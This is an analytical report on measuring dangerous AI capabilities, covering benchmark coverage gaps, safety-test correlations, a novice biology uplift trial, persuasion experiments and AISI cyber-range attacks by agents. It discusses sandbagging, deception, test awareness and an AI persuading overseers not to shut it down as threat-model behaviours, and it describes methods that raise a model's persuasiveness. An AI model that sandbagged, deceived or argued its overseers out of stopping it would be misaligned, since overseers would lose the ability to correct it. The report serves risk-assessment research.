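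The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which supplies *c* in the risk dashboard's formula, averages nine tests in version 5.0.1, grouped into four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, security is one of five subjects in a set of 66 tasks worth 10% of the index. Life sciences supply 19 of the 70 tasks in a test worth 15%, or about 4% of the index, and the question-and-answer tests probably include some more biology. Two components, worth 5% each, relate to conduct. One gives no credit for an office task if the model breaks a rule while doing it, and the other penalises confident wrong answers.

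Hendrycks and colleagues left specialised expertise and physical skills out of their AGI score. Planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) are two of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, which is only one of the score's ten domains.

METR's time horizon comes from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

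The table below shows whether these measures test ten abilities that threat models commonly name. "Tested" means some component requires the ability itself, "by proxy" means a component requires only a related skill, and "absent" means no component requires either. Some of the marks are debatable, especially "by proxy."

| Ability | Epoch index | Artificial Analysis index | AGI score | METR tasks |
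|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber skill | tested (2 of 59 benchmarks) | by proxy (some security tasks) | absent | tested |
| Biological and chemical know-how | by proxy (general science) | by proxy (general science) | by proxy (general science) | absent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | absent | absent | by proxy (theory of mind) | absent |
| Deception | absent | absent | by proxy (theory of mind) | absent |
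| Awareness of being tested | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Long-horizon strategy | by proxy (long tasks, games) | by proxy (office projects) | by proxy (planning exercises) | by proxy (long software tasks) |
| Acquiring money and computing power | by proxy (freelance jobs) | by proxy (office work) | absent | by proxy (software work) |
| Self-replication | absent | absent | absent | absent |
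| Coordination among copies | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| AI research | tested | by proxy (some model training) | absent | tested |

Only four of the forty entries are "tested", and all four concern hacking or AI research. Both abilities are close to ordinary software work, which developers sell and a computer can grade.

Every column includes long-horizon strategy, but only through loose proxies. In the Artificial Analysis index, the knowledge-work test with the largest weight is AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks belong to business projects lasting several weeks. But a model does each task in a separate run, and for later weeks it may receive standard files instead of its own earlier work. A bad decision in week one therefore can't ruin week three, whereas in a real campaign it could. The simulated office also has no opponent trying to defeat the model's plan.

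METR's long tasks come closer, since a typical one might involve debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems. But the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

The proxies for acquiring resources have a similar gap. The Epoch index includes the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether models can do freelance jobs, but not whether they can find clients, open an account and rent servers without attracting attention.

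METR's definition of a task excludes much of the work that coordinated copies of an AI system would be good at. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or AI systems could solve them in parallel. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but an attacker who can run a thousand copies is interested in such parallel work.

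Testing a system on similar tasks can also make it look less jagged. A forum post, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR’s time horizon*, looked for kinds of METR task on which AI does unusually well and found almost no clear signal. Its author still believes that AI is unusually good at some kinds of task. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can grade, and the author suspects the spike would be more noticeable among tasks unlike these.

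### Why the gaps arise

General indices leave out some dangerous abilities because the tests for them are kept private. Publishing a hard test of how to culture a pathogen, with a marking scheme, could help the people it is meant to guard against. Cyber tests are less hazardous to publish, but many still belong to governments and companies. Epoch AI had to read some of its cyber scores off published charts and take others from companies' safety reports.

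An index can miss the most interesting result when a tester publishes only some of its data. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the institute did not publish the model's average progress through the attack, which Epoch AI uses, so the cyber index couldn't include the result.

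Another reason is that tests are expensive and slow, especially for long tasks. METR generally hires professionals to do its tasks so it can measure how long they take people. METR (2026) doubled its stock of tasks lasting eight hours or more to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Testing one model takes at least one to two weeks, with six attempts at each task. By early 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the strongest models had nearly saturated even the enlarged set. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A test of strategy over several months would cost far more, and the model might be out of date before the test ended.

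Persuasion tests require human subjects, so they are expensive to repeat for each new model. Their results also fit badly into an index. Epoch AI accepts only scores that run from 0 to 1 for its index and leaves out ratings based on head-to-head contests, but a persuasion experiment usually measures how far people's opinions moved, which has no obvious maximum.

For other abilities, nobody agrees on what a correct answer would be. To score deception, a tester has to know what the model believes, because a lie and an honest mistake can look the same in a transcript. Awareness of being tested is even harder to score, since a model that notices the test and hides this may behave exactly like one that hasn't noticed. Artificial Analysis partly solves the problem for strategy in its office tasks, where three AI models act as judges and compare the quality of competing reports. That may work for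 a market analysis, but the judges can't establish that a plan for gaining political influence would succeed.

Some tests no longer distinguish between models because the models score near the maximum. When Epoch AI compared how well models find software flaws with how well they exploit them, it could not identify any unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Saturation also caused a public misunderstanding. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several of the first tests that compared them, so they looked about equally good at hacking until harder tests revealed a gap.

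### Whether a general score can fill the gaps

A general score could still stand in for a missing test if it correlated with the untested ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check this for safety tests. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component as a measure of its general capability. They then measured how strongly this score correlated with the models' results on each safety test.

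"Safetywashing" found that scores on many AI safety tests correlated closely with general capability. These included tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Scores on tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaking correlated with general capability much less. Two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, gave different results. The Brier score correlated very closely with general capability because it also rewards correct answers, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

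In tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models knew more about biological, chemical and cyber threats. A general index works best as a stand-in for this kind of test, because textbook knowledge of weapons is mostly a part of textbook knowledge in general. An analyst who sees a model near the top of the index can assume that it knows a lot about weapons, but would learn little from the index about whether the model gives that knowledge to anyone who asks.

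Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, before reasoning models became common. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check on newer systems in *DeepSight*, a set of safety-testing tools from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They gave 14 models the same nine tests of severe risks, including deception, manipulation, hazardous knowledge and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They did not calculate a general capability score, so their study is not a replication.

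Some of their results fit the earlier pattern. Among openly available models, those with more than 30 billion parameters scored higher than smaller ones on three honesty tests, by 13 points on DeceptionBench, 10 on BeHonest and 7 on MASK. Richard Ren, the lead author of *Safetywashing*, also led the work on MASK, which is meant to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It makes sense that the gap is smallest there, though the comparison involves only a handful of models.

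Safety rates for manipulation, by contrast, fell. Models from 2024 and early 2025 had rates of about 30% to 33%, while several from later in 2025 had rates between 1% and 5%. Rates then recovered to 23% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash, both from December 2025. General capability rose throughout this period, so a general index would not have shown the fall or the recovery. Zhang and colleagues connect the fall to reasoning, since reasoning models averaged 11.6% and the others about 30%.

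The team also calculated an overall score, the plain average of the nine results. The table gives that score and four of the nine results for five of the models. Every figure is a safety rate in percent, and higher means safer.

| Model (overall rank) | Overall | DeceptionBench | Manipulation | Hazardous knowledge | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (1st) | 74.9 | 96.7 | 1.1 | 93.2 | 95.3 |
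| GPT-4o (2nd) | 73.6 | 75.6 | 33.3 | 66.9 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (5th) | 70.9 | 78.3 | 4.4 | 55.8 | 99.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (9th) | 68.4 | 96.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 83.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (14th) | 62.1 | 58.9 | 11.1 | 61.8 | 100 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks first overall but ties for last on manipulation, while GLM-4.5-Air ranks last overall but ties for first on AI research. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the overall score and DeceptionBench is about 0.75, but it is only 0.33 for hazardous knowledge, 0.27 for manipulation and −0.05 for AI research. The overall score includes each of these tests, which somewhat inflates the correlations. Fourteen models are too few to estimate them precisely, but these results give no reason to trust the overall rank as a guide to any particular risk.

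Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety on one dimension does not carry over to others, and their results support this. Their claim that no model leads on more than two dimensions goes too far. GPT-4o leads on four if ties count, and the team counts a tie when it credits GLM-4.5-Air with the top score on AI research.

Averaging a different set of safety tests also changes how the models rank. On tests of ordinary harmful content, such as abusive or illegal requests, the team put the Kimi model in its lowest group. An analyst looking for the safest model would get a different answer from each of the two averages.

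### What a safety rate measures

A safety rate describes what a model did on a test, which depends on both capability and propensity. The hazardous-knowledge column shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Its test, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions with four options, so a model that guessed at random would get about 25% right. If the safety rate is the share of questions a model did not answer correctly, that model would score about 75%. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 93%, which lack of knowledge alone can't explain. It must have refused many questions or given answers that the marking software couldn't use.

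On the same reading, even DeepSeek-R1, the least safe of the 14, got fewer than half the questions right, although leading models do far better on questions about weapons-related biology and chemistry. The column probably reflects refusals and scoring more than what the models know. The difference matters to an analyst because an attacker may be able to get around a refusal, but jailbreaking a model can't give it knowledge it never learnt.

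The near-perfect rates on AI research have the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues take the average of 96.7% as a sign that alignment techniques work. It could also mean that the models weren't able to do much harm in that setting, in which case a more capable successor might score lower without any change in its inclinations. The team describes the manipulation score in some places as resistance to manipulation and in others as how hard it is to get a model to manipulate others. These descriptions concern different threats, so the score is hard to interpret.

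So the overall score ranks models on a mixture of refusal, honesty and inability. It doesn't show which models could carry out an attack, and an analyst can't use it to determine whether a model has all the abilities an attack requires.

### Dedicated tests and their limits

People who build general indices can fairly reply to much of this criticism that they never meant the indices to replace tests of specific dangers. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, which is designed to measure a broad ability rather than particular skills, and warns that a highly specialised model may score low. Artificial Analysis notes that its index may not suit every use.

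Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks and adds 34 to build a separate cyber score. On an earlier version of that score, with about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. TakeoverBench, a public tracker, pairs dangerous abilities such as cyber-offence and chemical weapons development with a benchmark for each. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its risk assessments draw on real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from companies, as well as time horizons.

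This answer mostly clears the index builders of blame, but analysts can still misuse the indices. The risk dashboard described earlier turns a general capability score directly into part of a safety grade. If it used the present Artificial Analysis index, that score would include no tests of persuasion, deception or self-replication.

Reweighting the existing components wouldn't help much. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, which weight abilities by how often they come up in that work. This is a good way to choose a model for an accountant, but an index for extortion built from the same components would still not measure how well a model frightens people.

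Dedicated tests also have gaps. Epoch AI scales each of its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can reveal a sudden jump like that of Mythos Preview but can't show whether hacking has been improving faster than general ability over the long run. Someone deciding whether to rely on the general index would want to know that. Coverage is also incomplete. One copy of TakeoverBench gave the best result on its chemistry benchmark as 66%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no update for 13 months. When METR updated its time horizons in May 2026, it had none for three recent models: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

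Where no dedicated result exists, a general score gives a reasonable order in which to test new models, because a model near the top is more likely to have most of the abilities on any list. But a general ranking can leave models out. The early version of Mythos Preview was on Epoch's cyber index but not on the general one, so anyone who chose models to test from the general ranking would have missed it.

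## Experiments with people: AI as adviser, laboratory assistant and persuader

General indices leave out persuasion partly because testing it requires human subjects. Researchers have nevertheless run large randomized experiments on persuasion, and others on office work and laboratory biology. When one group works with an AI system and another works without it, the difference in their performance is called uplift. In the persuasion experiments, the AI itself tries to persuade people, and researchers compare the results with those of a control group, other models or human persuaders. Unlike benchmarks, these experiments can show whether a high test score turns into an effect on what people do.

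### Consultants inside and outside the AI's range

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the 2023 experiment that gave jaggedness its name, also showed that uplift can be negative. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. The researchers judged eighteen of the tasks to be within the model's abilities, such as inventing a shoe for a neglected market and planning its launch. On these, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

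The researchers chose one further task because it lay outside GPT-4's range. The consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked sufficient by itself, but details in the interviews pointed to a different conclusion from the one GPT-4 tended to give. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it.

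So a person and an AI working together don't always perform as well as the better of the two would alone. Some performance is lost when one hands work to the other, and here the loss was larger than the model's contribution. A criminal might also do worse by taking an AI's advice on a step he could have managed himself.

The 19 points show how much misplaced trust can hurt performance on one task, not how often it does, since the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would fail. Later models might well handle that spreadsheet. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026), but the experiment tested a model from 2023. Evidence from ordinary workplaces gives the general pattern some support. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the average productivity of customer-support agents, though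 the gains varied substantially by worker and type of problem. Their study didn't include a task chosen to lie outside the assistant's range, so it does not replicate the negative result.

### Why a good average can mislead a user

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, cites both studies and asks why a tool with good average quality can be so unreliable on the case at hand. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, imagines tasks laid out along a line, so that neighbouring tasks have related answers. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. For a task *x* between two known points *a* and *b*, its expected squared error is

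σ² = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length, which makes long gaps dangerous.

Gans explains the consequence with a bridge whose pylons are the known points. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. A walker willing to accept an average of up to 6 metres might trust the engineer's figure and step onto a bridge he should have refused. When the pylons stand at random, as in Gans's main model, the average span underfoot is exactly twice the average span.

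The paradox depends on how the test samples tasks. The engineer mistakenly counts each gap once, whatever its length. A benchmark whose questions matched what users ask would give 6.8, and the paradox would disappear. But benchmark writers need questions with known answers, and those questions probably lie nearer the pylons than many real tasks do. The concern therefore seems reasonable, though Gans doesn't measure the size of the effect.

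Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average length of the span the walker is standing on falls to 3.4 metres, well within his limit, but he still spends 80% of his time on the long spans. In this model, larger AI systems become more reliable everywhere but remain just as uneven, so surprising failures can persist while headline scores rise.

Users can also gain by learning where the pylons are. Gans values the use of AI on a task at

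1 − σ²/q

and declining to use it at 0, where *q* is larger when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. With *q* = 1, which corresponds to the 6-metre limit, a walker who crosses everything blindly loses 0.13 per task on average. One who can tell the spans apart and crosses only the short ones gains 0.13 per task overall. The AI is the same in both cases.

This matters for threats because some attackers can tell the spans where the AI is reliable from those where it isn't, and others can't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a piece of code works and can discard the failures, so a jagged AI may be nearly as useful to him as its best answers. A beginner trying to grow cells may learn only days later that the advice was wrong, and then not know which part. Gans hasn't tested his model on data, and real tasks don't lie along a line, but the model gives a reason to expect that the same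 benchmark score will produce quite different uplift in different fields.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested beginners directly. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They had to work out, without a teacher, how to do a series of tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.

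All participants had internet access. A randomly chosen 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The team chose these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including some on which AI outscored human experts. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

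The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. Both the research team and a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected a very different result.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
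|---|---|---|
| The team's assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made the novices worse, and it isn't good evidence that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large harm and a large benefit from AI. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

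Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

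The team then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis it had not planned. The model estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice gained that much on each of three independent steps, their chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of about 2.7. The model's estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.32, again with a wide interval, so the trial gives no sign that small gains multiply along a pathway, though it doesn't rule this out.

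#### Why high scores gave so little uplift

The novices lacked skills that a question set doesn't measure, such as sterile handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the others, but they ordered the correct ones at about the same rate.

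Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and use technical terms a novice wouldn't know. An expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The participants seem to have discovered this problem gradually. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group increasingly believed that AI would have helped.

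Poor use of the models may have contributed. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before the trial began, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. However, people who used the models more didn't succeed more often at cell culture, so asking too few questions doesn't fully explain the result.

The comparison group also matters. These novices could already search the web, read scientific papers and watch demonstrations. A model that knows everything in a textbook may add little for someone who has the textbook. A benchmark score measures what the model knows, while uplift depends on how much of that knowledge the person couldn't otherwise get or use.

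A capability profile giving these models high marks for biological knowledge would have been accurate but a bad guide to what a beginner could do with them, because knowledge was only one of the capabilities required and apparently not the one most participants lacked. The expert attackers Transformer worries about already have manual skill, so the models' knowledge might make more difference to them. The trial recruited no experts, so it didn't test this.

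It also leaves out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The team supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and treated the tasks separately, so participants never had to carry one product through the entire process. However, the result may understate what current models can do, because the models tested are now old. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and developers have since released several stronger generations. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, especially if developers connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. The interval's upper end of 2.62 is best read as a limit on how much chatbots helped novices in mid-2025.

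### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An AI can persuade people entirely through text, without a laboratory. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

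The team wanted to know which of several changes makes a model more persuasive. They varied its scale, measured by the computation used in its initial training, and its post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learnt to predict text. They also varied the instructions they gave the model and whether it had personal information about the participant.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
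|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 1.59 |
| A hundred times more | 3.19 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Selecting each reply for persuasiveness, openly available models | 2.32 |
| Selecting each reply for persuasiveness, developers' own finished models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
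| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The figures for scale come from a line fitted to all the models, and the hundredfold figure extends that line far beyond any model tested. Among models that the big developers post-trained themselves, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, while GPT-4.5, which probably took several times as much computation to train, moved them by 10.51.

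This shows that persuasion can improve without a larger model, but size isn't the same as general capability. OpenAI may have improved GPT-4o in many ways between the two versions, so a general score might have risen too. The row on selected replies is better evidence. For this test, the researchers trained a separate model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one.

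Selection raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the far larger 2024 version of GPT-4o. The procedure didn't change the model itself, so its scores on mathematics, coding and every other benchmark in a general index would have stayed the same. An analyst watching the index would have had no warning that the model had become more persuasive.

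Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the biggest models. That is probably right in the long run, but the small model in their experiment relied on a much more capable reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's own service, to score what it wrote. Anyone copying the method would need a comparable reward model and tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. Such data are expensive, but anyone who can get people to talk to a chatbot and answer a survey can collect them.

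The same method would work less well for dangerous abilities where success is hard to check. Scoring tens of thousands of attempts to culture a pathogen would require a very large laboratory, so a small model seems much less likely to gain biological skill this way.

#### Facts, true or not

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to listen patiently as political canvassers sometimes do, were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

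When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When a large open model was told to invent information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. A developer who trained a model only to persuade could therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

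### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The six AI models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

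To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues for debate, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
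|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual had a clear advantage over the AI. The highest of 318 separate estimates for human persuaders was 4 points below the AI's average. The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, so its lead didn't depend on the choice of issue.

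Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them, reading their old transcripts, and seeing what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote somewhat longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same round of the study.

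The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The AI argued about as well as an elite human at similar length and speed, so its superhuman ability lay in how much it could say.

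This makes persuasion an unusual entry in a capability profile, because an index that marks answers for correctness gives no credit for speed. A test that compared one short AI message with one short human message would probably have found them about equally persuasive. A threat model's persuasion requirement would have to specify the channel, since an AI that out-argues a champion in an unrestricted chat may only equal one where messages are short and slow. The experiment didn't test speech. The platform also hampered the humans by disabling copying and pasting and preventing them from typing while they waited for a reply. Human persuaders in a real campaign could paste in prepared answers, which would reduce some of the AI's speed advantage.

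#### From opinions to money

The ability to change people's opinions can be separate from the ability to change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues had earlier found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act politically. For their last experiment, they therefore changed the AI's instructions, telling it to explain what a donation would achieve. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000.

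People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those in a control conversation, over three times the 6.6 pence increase among people who talked to a canvasser. Actual giving is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but the sums were tiny and came from a bonus the participants had just received. A fraudster would have to get much larger sums from people with good reasons to be careful.

Most of the effect didn't last. In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, in a follow-up it hadn't originally planned. Among 2,782 people from the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

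How much the fading matters depends on the threat. An attacker who wants someone to send money or reveal a password needs to succeed only once, so the immediate effect is the relevant one. Someone trying to shift a country's politics would need the change in opinion to last until an election, or would have to keep talking to voters. The experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

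### When no person is helping

An uplift trial measures a person and an AI system working together, so its result can underestimate or overestimate what the system could do by itself. In the laboratory trial, the beginners' limited practical skill and judgement may have held the pair back. A system that controlled laboratory machines, or sent instructions to a paid technician, wouldn't have to explain cell culture to an undergraduate. The small uplift in that trial therefore doesn't limit what automated systems could do, but it also doesn't show that the models could do such work.

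People also catch the AI's mistakes. A consultant who doubted GPT-4's reading of the spreadsheet could ignore it, but an agent working alone has nobody to reject its bad answers. Good results from human and AI teams may include many small corrections that researchers never recorded, so a large uplift doesn't imply that the AI would succeed without the person.

The persuasion experiments come closest to independent action, because the AI wrote its own messages. But the researchers recruited the participants, paid them about £12 an hour, opened the chat and told the model which position to defend. Participants in the opinion experiments spent a median of 14 minutes with the AI. An AI running its own campaign would need accounts that pass identity checks and a way to hold the attention of strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues count both access and attention among the barriers to large-scale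 influence. The models were also following instructions, so the results measure capability, not any propensity to manipulate people unasked.

Some loss-of-control scenarios involve a system that persuades its overseers not to stop it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger, and their finding that AI can beat a world champion at text debate makes it harder to dismiss. But the people in their experiments had no particular reason to resist and no stake in the outcome. An overseer would know that the arguments came from the AI, and could check its claims against other records and restrict it to short messages at a human pace. In these experiments, limiting both length and pace removed the AI's lead over the debaters.

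## Tests of AI agents on dangerous tasks

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal through software tools and chooses its own steps, sometimes for days. Testers know more about agents in cybersecurity than in any other dangerous field. Testing whether an agent can break into a computer network requires no human participants, unlike the persuasion experiments, which needed thousands, and a computer can check the result. The best-documented tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

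### A 32-step attack

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to find a weakness in one target and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a better result from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the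 same model). The general scores in this table come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Epoch index | Attempts that finished The Last Ones | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| Mythos Preview, first version | none | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | none | 6 of 10 | not stated |

GPT-5.5 scores only 3.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the general index, a gap of about three months of ordinary progress, but it could complete an attack that Opus 4.6 never completed. Mythos Preview, which is not listed on the index, performed best.

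Small gains in reliability at each step can produce this kind of jump in an agent's ability to carry out a whole attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt. The agent then finishes with probability p³², which is 3% if *p* is 90%, 30% if it is 96.3%, and 60% if it is 98.4%. This is only a rough picture, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often try again.

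The range was also easier than a real target. AISI gave the agents network access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the agent.

A failed attempt can also be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. But the model got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. For this reason, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that a good test should show which parts of an attack an agent can and cannot do, as well as how often it succeeds overall.

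### Has hacking run ahead of general ability?

AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, using a separate set of short, self-contained tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of AI models on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. Epoch's general index kept rising by about 14 points a year. Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier, which is close to that rate. At face value, progress in hacking sped up while general progress did not.

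"Doubling every few months" and "14 points a year" can both describe steady progress, because a horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The more important question is whether the pace changed. The drop in AISI's estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 may partly come from having more data, because AISI fits its trend to a small number of models and had even fewer for its earlier estimates. The 4.7-month doubling time is also slightly longer than the 4.2 months that AISI calculates for METR's software tasks. So up to February 2026, there is little sign that hacking ability was improving faster than general software skill.

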